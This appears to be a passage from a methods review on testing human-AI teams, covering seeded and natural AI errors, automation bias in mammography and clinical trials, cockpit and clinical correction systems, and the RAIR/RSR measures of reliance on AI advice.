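Experimenters can use the system's real mistakes or make up wrong outputs. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes by a commercial program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, so the experimenters didn't have to guess what a plausible mistake by this program would look like. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 false alarms, with laboratory results or three years of follow-up as the ground truth.

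Real errors are slow to collect, and a new version of the model may no longer make them. Incident reports are also biased, because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. A trial most needs the errors that nobody caught, and finding them requires a ground truth that does not depend on users' complaints.

Seeded errors avoid this difficulty because the experimenters know how many there are. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI program to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and needed both natural and seeded errors to evaluate it. Human researchers examined 316 mistakes that the program had reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 as genuine. This measured how reliable its reports were, but not how many mistakes it had missed. To estimate that, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the program found 60% of them. A trial of human reviewers that uses natural errors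 also can't measure how many they miss unless every case has an independently known answer.

Seeding also lets testers choose the class, severity and timing of an error, but an experimenter will tend to write the kind of mistake a person would make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about research done by AI agents, argues that training on human feedback favours output that looks correct to human judges. The remaining errors would then be ones people find hard to see. Though not a measurement, this argument gives reason to suspect that people catch seeded errors more easily than natural ones.

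The choice of cases can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

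The experimenters inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the models behind the traffic light to make the same ones. When an error arises naturally, language models trained on similar text may well share it, and the light could then be green when it should be red. The trial is good evidence that physicians respond to a warning, but weaker evidence that the warning would appear when they need it.

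A practical compromise is to collect real errors, work out what they have in common and then build the same fault into new cases. If the real assistant tends to ignore temporary closures, the testers can write a case in which an airport of their choice is temporarily closed. This lets them control the timing and severity of the mistake while still using one that the system makes.

### How people respond to wrong output

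In an influential early experiment on wrong AI advice in mammography, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 and deliberately wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

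| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. The study compares wrong suggestions with correct ones and has no readings without AI, so the gap in accuracy must combine help from the correct suggestions with harm from the wrong ones. Sánchez adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that AI can mislead radiologists, but it does not measure how often this happens in clinics.

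Wrong advice also affects diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI, and they could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

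The average covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, the loss among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points. Both assumptions are rough, since a physician who discovers one error might, for example, reject good advice on the next case. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

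Omissions can do as much damage as false advice. In the study by Taib and colleagues, ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with it. On the cancers that the program missed, their median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The program had left these cancers unmarked, and the readers apparently took that as reassurance.

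The same readers improved on the program's false alarms, as their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that suggests why. The program marked three areas on one healthy mammogram, with suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the program. The low scores may have reassured readers who were already worried. If so, a tester who lists this case as a false alarm misjudges its effect, and the case description needs to include the displayed score.

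Another explanation is that readers became less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. All the readers worked without AI first, so the order may have contributed. Ruling this out would have required half of them to start with the AI.

Human reviewers can miss false statements about as often as omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. But language models acting as reviewers overlooked omissions in particular, so developers who use a language model to estimate how hard each case is will get misleading estimates for omissions.

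There is less direct evidence on persuasive explanations. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The content of the advice may therefore matter more than its source. Sánchez also warns that an explanation generated after the fact can increase trust without helping clinicians tell right output from wrong. Testers can measure the effect of an explanation by giving one group the wrong answer alone and another group the same answer with its explanation.

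### How often errors should appear, and in what order

The AI was wrong in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 47% of the cases in Taib and colleagues' experiment, and half of the cases for the physicians who received flawed advice. These error rates are far higher than most hospitals or airlines would tolerate. Researchers use them to get enough errors from a short session, but such frequent errors can change how people behave.

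People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, notes that false negatives in breast screening rise as prevalence falls. He assumes that about 0.4% of people screened in North America have breast cancer. An AI's errors are also rare among many unremarkable cases, so crews that catch 60% of errors in a trial where every third proposal is wrong may catch a much smaller share when one proposal in 500 is wrong.

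A test with many AI errors makes people more cautious only if they notice the errors. The inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment rated only a fifth of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, so many of them may never have realised how unreliable the system was. Testers should ask participants afterwards how often they thought the AI had been wrong. If participants noticed most of the errors, their results probably overstate how well people would do in real use.

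Once people notice a failure, they use the system differently. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A random draw set the price, and participants bought the chance at that price only if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

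The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. A participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration, and who did not mind the risk, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. By this standard, participants bid too little for a reliable tool and did not lower their bids enough as failures increased. The comparison is imperfect because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted their ability to write them well.

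The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the bids of 23 and 25 cents did not differ significantly. This suggests that the number of visible failures matters more than whether they occur on easy or hard tasks. But the participants always learned whether the tool had succeeded, so the study does not show whether they would have caught the errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

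The order of the cases therefore needs as much planning as their number. An error in the first case makes participants suspicious of everything after it, while an error after thirty correct cases finds them trusting. Testers can choose between several designs, and each has a price:

| Design | What testers learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One error after a long run of correct cases | How people respond once they trust the system | Many hours for one error per participant |
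| Many errors in mixed order | How responses differ between classes of error | Participants become alert, so detection may look too good |
| Two groups with different error rates | How much frequency affects detection | About twice as many participants |
| The same error early for some and late for others | How much earlier experience with the system matters | More versions to prepare |
| Occasional seeded errors in everyday work | How people behave at close to real error rates | Staff must consent, and something must stop each error before it does harm |

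A variation on the third design uses cases that people have already handled in normal work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took mammograms that radiologists had already assessed in routine screening and put them into a test in which half of the cases showed cancer. This lets researchers compare how radiologists judged the same images in routine work and in the test.

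For the diversion assistant, a reasonable plan would combine the first two designs. Each crew flies several sessions in which the assistant is right, then gets the closed-runway case without warning. The crews then go through a block of shorter cases with the other classes of error. The testers report the first error separately because it is the only one the crews met before they had reason to be suspicious. They later weight the results to match real error rates, which corrects how much each kind of case counts in the total but cannot correct for the crews being more alert after the first error.

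Another drawback of this plan is the need for secrecy. Participants should know beforehand that the trial may include faults of any kind, and hear afterwards which ones it contained. Pilots at the same airline talk to each other, so the first crew to learn about the closed runway could tell the others before their trials. Testers can ask crews not to discuss the trial, delay the full explanation until the last crew has flown, or prepare several versions with different airports and faults.

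## Cases in which the person is wrong and the AI must correct them

Experimenters can script an AI's mistake, but they can't instruct a captain to believe something false. If they tell him to pretend that airport B still has its long runway, he will know it doesn't and will back down as soon as the assistant objects. Real captains back down less easily because they have reasons for their plan and have often just announced it to a colleague. A full test of human error therefore needs someone who is sincerely mistaken, while the assistant can still prevent the harm.

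An actor playing the captain can test whether the assistant notices a bad plan and objects, because that depends only on what the captain says and does. Testing whether the captain changes his mind requires a captain who is sincerely mistaken, because that depends on what he believes. Testers should decide which they want to learn about before they choose a method.

### Provoking a real mistake

The simplest method is to give participants a hard case and wait for some of them to get it wrong. If four crews in ten wrongly choose B, testers need about 50 crews to see 20 make the mistake. They can use the other 30 to see how the assistant treats people who are right.

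Crews who mistakenly choose B are probably weaker or more tired than the rest, and this can bias a comparison between two assistants. If one assistant prompts good habits early in the flight, only the most stubborn crews may still choose B, and that assistant will seem bad at persuading people. To avoid this, the simulator can randomly assign the assistant to object or stay silent after a captain announces B, so that both groups consist of crews who have already made the mistake.

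Misleading cues make errors more common. The best cues are true facts that suggest the wrong choice, such as clear weather at B. If testers instead give the crew a false chart, a crew that trusts it has done nothing wrong, and the trial measures how people respond to bad information from a trusted source.

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues combined hard cases with true but misleading cues. They recruited 23 pilots to fly a Beech G36, a small propeller aircraft, out of the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado, in a desktop simulator. The scenarios recreated conditions from real accidents. The air was at 39°C and the aircraft at its maximum weight, so it could barely climb. A 10-knot wind from the east gave pilots a good textbook reason to take off towards the east, but taking off towards the west was safer because the runway slopes upwards to the east and a canyon closes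 in beyond it.

The first flight also had a hidden engine fault. The engine reached 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700, and only one gauge showed this. The correct response was not to take off. In the second flight the engine was sound, but the correct flap setting was the opposite of what most pilots learn in training aircraft, and the pilots had to find it in a 419-page handbook.

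With this method, some errors may come from the laboratory setting. The pilots did not know the aircraft and could not feel it move, which matters a great deal in real flying, so Arnold and colleagues allowed two attempts at the second flight.

Time pressure and startle also produce errors, but testers can't predict which ones, so the assistant and the scoring must be ready for any of several mistakes. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, startle typically disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. It also makes the assistant's correction harder to take in. These conditions are realistic for a product meant for emergencies. But a crew planning a diversion normally has minutes to think, so an artificial deadline would produce mistakes that the same crew would not make in service.

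### A cockpit assistant that speaks first

Some of the pilots at Telluride flew with LISA, an assistant that tracks the aircraft's position, speed and engine data, compares them with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, and gives short warnings without being asked. The control group had Claude 3 Opus, a language model that could search aviation documents and answered only when a pilot typed or spoke a question.

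In the first flight, every pilot in the control group took off and crashed, while 80% of the pilots with LISA avoided the accident. In the second, 36% of the control group climbed to a safe height, compared with all of the pilots with LISA.

Nine of the eleven control pilots did not consult the language model during the second flight. The other two did, and both crashed after it gave them the wrong flap setting, the one that suits most training aircraft. The answer confirmed what the pilots already half believed, so a case of human error became one in which both the person and the AI were wrong. The paper's percentages imply that five of the nine pilots who didn't consult the model also crashed, so it is hard to say how much the wrong answer contributed. A newer model might well answer correctly, but a system that only responds to questions would still depend on the pilot asking one.

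The difference between the groups is large, and the experiment is good evidence that LISA helped in these two situations. It can't show that LISA helped because it spoke first, since its messages were also shorter and drew on accidents like the ones the researchers had recreated. No group flew without an assistant. Arnold and colleagues don't state how many pilots had LISA, and 80% of the 12 volunteers outside the control group is not a whole number. They reported only pilots who agreed to fly in the conditions, which may explain the discrepancy.

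One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, then blamed it for not preventing the accidents. A score based on the final outcome would count this as LISA's failure, even though it had warned the pilot.

### Scripted requests, confederates and replays

Three other methods let testers control when the mistake occurs. The one that needs the fewest resources is a scripted wrong request. An experimenter types or reads out "Give me the best arrival route into B", and the testers see whether the assistant mentions the closed runway. They can repeat this with hundreds of wordings and without pilots. The method can't show whether pilots would accept the correction, because nobody involved believes in the plan.

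A confederate is someone who appears to be an ordinary participant but works for the experimenters. In the diversion, a confederate captain announces B, and the real participant is the first officer. The trial then shows whether a first officer supports the assistant against a senior colleague, as the copilot at Überlingen supported TCAS, but not whether a captain would change his mind. The confederate needs rehearsal to argue equally hard in every flight, and pilots from a small airline may wonder why they have never met this captain.

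In a replay, participants first solve a set of cases alone. Some weeks later, the testers bring back the cases each person got wrong, with new airport names, and the assistant objects if the person repeats the mistake. The error is genuine, and the testers know in advance what it is likely to be. But some people will get the case right the second time without help, so the assistant should not object in a random half of the replayed cases. People are also less committed to a plan from last month than a captain is to one just announced, so they may give it up more readily.

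Replays can also test the opposite situation, in which people see their own work and think a machine produced it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Strategic Conformance*, recorded how air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft and later showed them these solutions as a machine's advice. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than solutions in a different style, but still rejected some of their own.

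These rejections suggest that people may refuse a correct output because of its source. Controllers might also have rejected some of these solutions because a controller doesn't always solve the same traffic the same way. Testers can separate the two explanations by telling some controllers that a solution came from a machine and others that it came from a colleague. They can make the same comparison in the diversion case. If captains accept "B's long runway is closed" from the controller but reject it from the assistant, better airport data will not solve the problem.

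### Consent and debriefing

As with AI errors, participants can agree beforehand to faults in general but not to a particular trap. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the research has significant value and no effective alternative is feasible, and forbids it where researchers expect it to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

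Giving participants a general warning doesn't necessarily ruin a well-designed case. Arnold and colleagues told participants that the scenarios they would fly were based on real accidents, and everyone in the control group still took off with a failing engine.

Errors that a test provokes in people can upset them more than the AI's errors do. A crew that accepted the assistant's bad choice of airport can blame the assistant, but a pilot who chose the wrong runway knows that the fatal mistake was their own, even if it was only simulated. Some of the pilots in the Telluride study were deeply affected by their crashes and took part in a detailed exit interview. A good debriefing explains how the case made the error likely and how many others made it. It also corrects every false belief that the trial created or reinforced, including unplanned ones, because a pilot who leaves with the wrong flap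 setting in mind is in more danger than before.

Testers should promise not to pass individual results to employers or licensing authorities. Without that promise, the people most worried about their performance will not volunteer, and the others may fly far more cautiously than usual.

Researchers may not provoke errors in the care of real patients, so trials in clinics have to rely on the mistakes that clinicians make anyway. These mistakes are realistic, but they have no known correct answer.

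### The stages of a correction

Between the captain's announcement and the aircraft's arrival at a suitable airport, seven steps have to succeed.

| Stage | What should happen in the diversion | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The assistant compares the captain's plan with the closure notice | It has the notice but no way of knowing that the captain has chosen B |
| Decide to speak | It treats the conflict as a reason to interrupt | It files the closure among minor remarks about B |
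| Time it | It objects while A is still within reach | It objects after the crew have committed to B, or in the middle of an urgent radio call |
| Deliver it | The crew receive the fact that matters | It says "consider alternatives" without mentioning the runway, or nobody notices the message |
| Hold or withdraw | It keeps its objection if the captain merely insists, and drops it if he reports that the runway has reopened | It capitulates, or goes on objecting after the reason has gone |
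| Uptake | The captain checks the notice and gives up B | He dismisses the objection, or acknowledges it and flies on |
| Repair | The crew choose A and recalculate the fuel | They give up B and choose C, which is out of range |

If each of the seven stages succeeded in 90% of the cases that reached it, only about 48% of all errors would be completely corrected (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Testers who record the result of each stage can tell the developer which stages fail. They can also test the first five stages with a method that takes fewer resources and save sincere mistakes, which take more, for the last two.

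The clinic network Penda Health had failures at several of these stages in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat patients without a doctor present.

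The first version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback. The second version checks the notes in the background each time the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still keep the original decision.

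Penda struggled to get the program's feedback to clinicians in time. It first tried checking the notes when the patient left the room for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and taking them back was awkward. Some clinicians also wrote their notes so late that the patient might already have the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. When many clinics used the program at once, its answers arrived too late to be useful, and engineers had to rebuild it to answer in less than three seconds on average.

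Deciding when the AI should speak needed as much work. Early versions raised red alerts about details missing from a patient's history. The details were reasonable to ask for, but acting on every alert would have required too big a change in how Penda's clinicians wrote their notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In testing, dismissing one alert could trigger another check of a half-written note and another alert. Penda also found that, before it added the green tick, clinicians who saw nothing waited in case a warning was still coming.

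WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a correction that worked at every stage. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The program displayed a yellow signal to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. To correct her, the program only had to point out a fact that didn't fit her plan. When testers write a human-error case, they should therefore accept a question that directs the person to the problem as a correction, even if the AI doesn't name the right answer.

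### False corrections as controls

An assistant that objected to every plan would score perfectly in a trial made up only of human-error cases, so each case needs a matched version in which the person is right. The simplest version has the same captain, weather and plan to fly to B, but B's long runway is open. The assistant should then say nothing, or at most confirm the plan.

A second control tests the crew. The runway is open, but the assistant relies on an old notice and objects anyway. The captain should check the current notices and keep to B. This is an AI-error case in which the error is an objection. It shows whether crews who accept good corrections do so because they have checked them, since a crew that accepts every objection will do well in the human-error cases but badly in this one.

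The proportion of test cases in which the person is wrong affects how often the assistant's objections are justified. Suppose an assistant objects to 90% of wrong plans and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half the plans are wrong, nine in ten of its objections are justified, and participants quickly learn to follow them. In service, perhaps two plans in 100 are wrong. For every 100 plans, the assistant would then raise 1.8 justified objections and 9.8 unjustified ones, so only about one in six would be right. Crews may soon stop listening, and the uptake measured in the trial will not last.

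Arnold and colleagues had no control of this kind. Both of their flights called for warnings, so a device that advised every pilot to stay on the ground would have passed the first one. They don't report how many unnecessary alerts LISA gave, so it is unclear whether pilots would still heed its alerts after many uneventful flights.

The right strictness also depends on how much harm a false correction could do. If a crew is diverting with an hour of spare fuel, a mistaken objection means they spend a minute checking the notices. Just before take-off, or with little fuel left, it could push them into a worse decision than the one they had made. Testers should therefore place some false corrections at moments when the crew has little time to check them.

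### A critic for blood-bank staff

Developers were building systems to correct people long before language models. Many of these were critiquing systems. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, points out that such systems can work with limited knowledge. They have to recognise certain faults but do not have to solve the whole problem.

AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant, is one of the best-studied examples. Before a transfusion, laboratory staff have to work out which antibodies a patient's blood contains, since some of these would attack the donor's blood. This takes many steps of inference from test results, and a technologist who rules out an antibody too early can confidently reach the wrong answer. AIDA follows the technologist's steps on the screen and comments when a step looks mistaken.

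*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who had the critic with others who had no decision support. Over four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). Unaided professionals make mistakes on such cases in practice, so the researchers did not have to script any errors.

A pilot study with 32 certified technologists compared two system designs. In the first, the computer completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. In the second, the technologist did the analysis and the computer criticised it. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports 29% more errors with the first design than with the second, probably because people who do the analysis themselves keep track of the evidence and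 can better judge what the computer tells them. The result does not show how either design compares with working alone.

In the group's main paper, *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (1999), Guerlain and colleagues included a case that AIDA lacked the knowledge to handle, a test missing from many later trials. Technologists who used the critic made no misdiagnoses in the cases it was designed for. Some of them got the case beyond its knowledge wrong, but overall they did no worse on it than technologists without the critic.

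That comparison matters because a critic can do harm without saying anything false. If it overlooks an error, its user may take the silence for approval and skip a check they would have made alone. Testers can detect this harm only if the trial includes errors the critic can't detect and a group that works without the critic. In the diversion, testers could let the captain make a mistake about something the assistant has no data on, such as a strike by the fuel suppliers at A, and see whether crews with the assistant discover it more slowly than crews without one. AIDA's result is encouraging, but it rests on a single case of this type and on users who had to do the whole analysis themselves.

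### Correcting clinicians in Kenya

AI Consult had a much larger test from 30 January to 18 April 2025, when Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the program handled 20,589 of the study's visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. For the second group, the program ran in what Penda called shadow mode. It checked the notes and recorded its signals but displayed nothing, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

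Hiding alerts that may be right raises an ethical question. A Kenyan ethics committee approved the study, and when anyone reported harm to a patient in the second group, the researchers examined whether a hidden alert could have prevented it. Testers who use shadow mode should also decide beforehand whether somebody will read the hidden alerts in time to act on an emergency.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, looked for errors in the notes of 5,666 visits. The first column of figures below shows how much less common errors were with AI Consult after the first month. The other columns show how often the physicians found an error, in both groups combined, when AI Consult's last signal was red, yellow or green.

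| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Errors after red | Errors after yellow | Errors after green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The program clearly helped clinicians write notes with fewer errors. Its colours were also informative about diagnosis and treatment, but not about the choice of tests. The program missed errors in a third of the treatment plans it marked with a green tick, and a tick could make a clinician less likely to look again. Physicians found no serious error in more than half of the diagnoses that stayed red. Some of those red signals, not all of which were displayed to clinicians, were presumably false corrections that clinicians would be right to resist.

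These figures can't give an exact rate of false corrections because the ground truth is weak. When two physicians judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (Fleiss' kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The physicians also saw only the notes, and a program that reminds people to write things down will improve the notes even where the care stays the same. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

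The study's most useful findings concern whether clinicians acted on the alerts. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with at least one red signal unresolved. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the program faster, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked. The rate fell to 20% with the program and stayed at 40% without it. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the program, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They were 12.7% lower afterwards, so a short trial with new users would have missed most of the benefit.

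Clinicians ranked by their unresolved red signals can improve their scores by accepting false corrections or by wording notes to avoid a red signal. Developers who use this measure should check it against cases in which the red signal is wrong.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients benefited. In a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without AI Consult. Treatment failures within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that did not go away, occurred in 2.2% of patients treated with AI Consult and 2.0% of those treated without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers again rated the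 notes better when clinicians had AI Consult.

Notes can improve while outcomes stay the same, because most patients in primary care recover even after an imperfect decision. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Few developers can run a trial that large, which is one reason to build human-error cases in which a missed correction has a visible and serious consequence.

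The trial also examined individual corrections more closely than the earlier study did. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. The last figure is not the rate of false corrections, because safe advice can still address a problem that the clinician did not have.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of these encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716. At least 484 of those responses came from clinicians who had followed the advice fully or partly, because only 232 did not follow it. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, many of these clinicians probably corrected one thing and left another unchanged. A test that records only whether the person accepted the correction would count these cases as successes.

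## Measuring decisions in both directions

After a trial of the diversion assistant, testers know which airport the captain first preferred, which one the assistant proposed and which one the crew finally chose for each flight. They can calculate the simplest measures from these facts without knowing who was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

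Neither measure shows whether the crews decided well. Suppose the captain and the assistant disagree on 100 flights, and the assistant is right on 60 of them. Crews that follow it on exactly those 60 make no mistakes. Crews that follow it on all 40 flights where it is wrong, and on 20 where it is right, end up at a suitable airport only 20 times. Both have a switch fraction of 60%. A useful measure has to separate the human-error cases from the AI-error cases.

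### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The most common way of doing this comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The person decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In four of them the person and the AI agree from the start, and Schemmer and colleagues leave these out because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. The other four give two ratios:

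- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of human-error cases in which the person ends up with the right answer, divided by all human-error cases.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of AI-error cases in which the person ends up with the right answer, divided by all AI-error cases.

A low RAIR means people under-rely on the AI, because they keep their own mistakes when it offers the right answer. A low RSR means they over-rely on it.

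The two ratios are informative only together. A crew that always follows the assistant has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one that tosses a coin at every disagreement has 0.5 for both. When there are only two options, the ratios add up to 1 for anyone who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. Testers can therefore read the excess over 1 as a rough sign that people distinguish good advice from bad.

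RAIR and RSR should be measured separately because explanations can affect them differently. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, explanations affected RAIR in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 participants but had no significant effect on RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show examples with explanations that point to features of the case. RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with examples than with features alone (99% confidence interval), but RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation (95% confidence interval). The examples may simply have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer.

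A single combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

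The opposite can happen too. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice. Some participants also practised on eight examples, four of which the AI got wrong. The researchers hoped the practice would teach them when to trust the AI, but these participants just relied on it less.

### Asking for a judgement before the advice

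Testers can't calculate either ratio without a first judgement. If the assistant proposes A and the crew fly to A, they may have followed good advice or wanted A all along. If they fly to B after bad advice, they might have chosen B anyway. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether the AI led a competent person into an error or the person would have failed without it.

Asking for that judgement can change what people do next. A captain who has to name an airport first must look at the weather and the notices, so he may notice a bad proposal that he would otherwise have accepted, which would raise RSR. But he has also committed himself in front of the first officer, so he may defend his choice more stubbornly, which would lower RAIR.

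The size of these effects is unsettled. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's prediction together with the question. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, re-examined the data and found that the best result people could have achieved differed between the two groups. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that both groups used the advice equally well.

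How much this matters depends on the product. A system that criticises a finished plan always receives the person's judgement first, so the test resembles normal use. COMBI instead gives the crew a list of airports before they have chosen one. For such a system, testers can ask half of the crews for a first choice and not ask the other half. They can then calculate the two ratios from the crews they asked, and compare the final decisions of both halves to see how much the question changed them. Testers can also have the same people decide without AI some weeks earlier, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms, or use a separate group without AI.

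### From test results to real use

Suppose a trial contains 40 human-error cases and 40 AI-error cases. In the human-error cases, 30 captains switch to the assistant's correct proposal, so RAIR is 0.75. In the AI-error cases, 28 captains keep their own correct choice, so RSR is 0.70. The captains are right in 40 of the 80 cases before the advice and in 58 after it, so the assistant's advice raises their accuracy by 22.5 percentage points.

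The developer can't promise an airline the same improvement, because the testers chose how many cases of each kind to include. In real use, human-error cases might make up 12% of decisions and AI-error cases 3%. The testers have to give each ratio the weight of its own kind of case:

| Kind of case | Result in the trial | Share of real decisions | Effect per 100 real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
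| Human error | 30 of 40 switch | 12% | 9.0 wrong decisions corrected |
| AI error | 12 of 40 give way | 3% | 0.9 right decisions spoiled |

The gain over the person alone is 0.12 × 0.75 − 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points. A developer can estimate the two shares by running the assistant silently during normal work, as Penda did in shadow mode, and later determining who was right.

As in Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, the crews do better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two, which here is the assistant. The assistant alone would be right in every human-error case and wrong in every AI-error case. Compared with that, the crews gain 2.1 percentage points (0.03 × 0.70) by resisting its errors and lose 3 (0.12 × 0.25) by ignoring its corrections, a net loss of 0.9 points even though both ratios look good.

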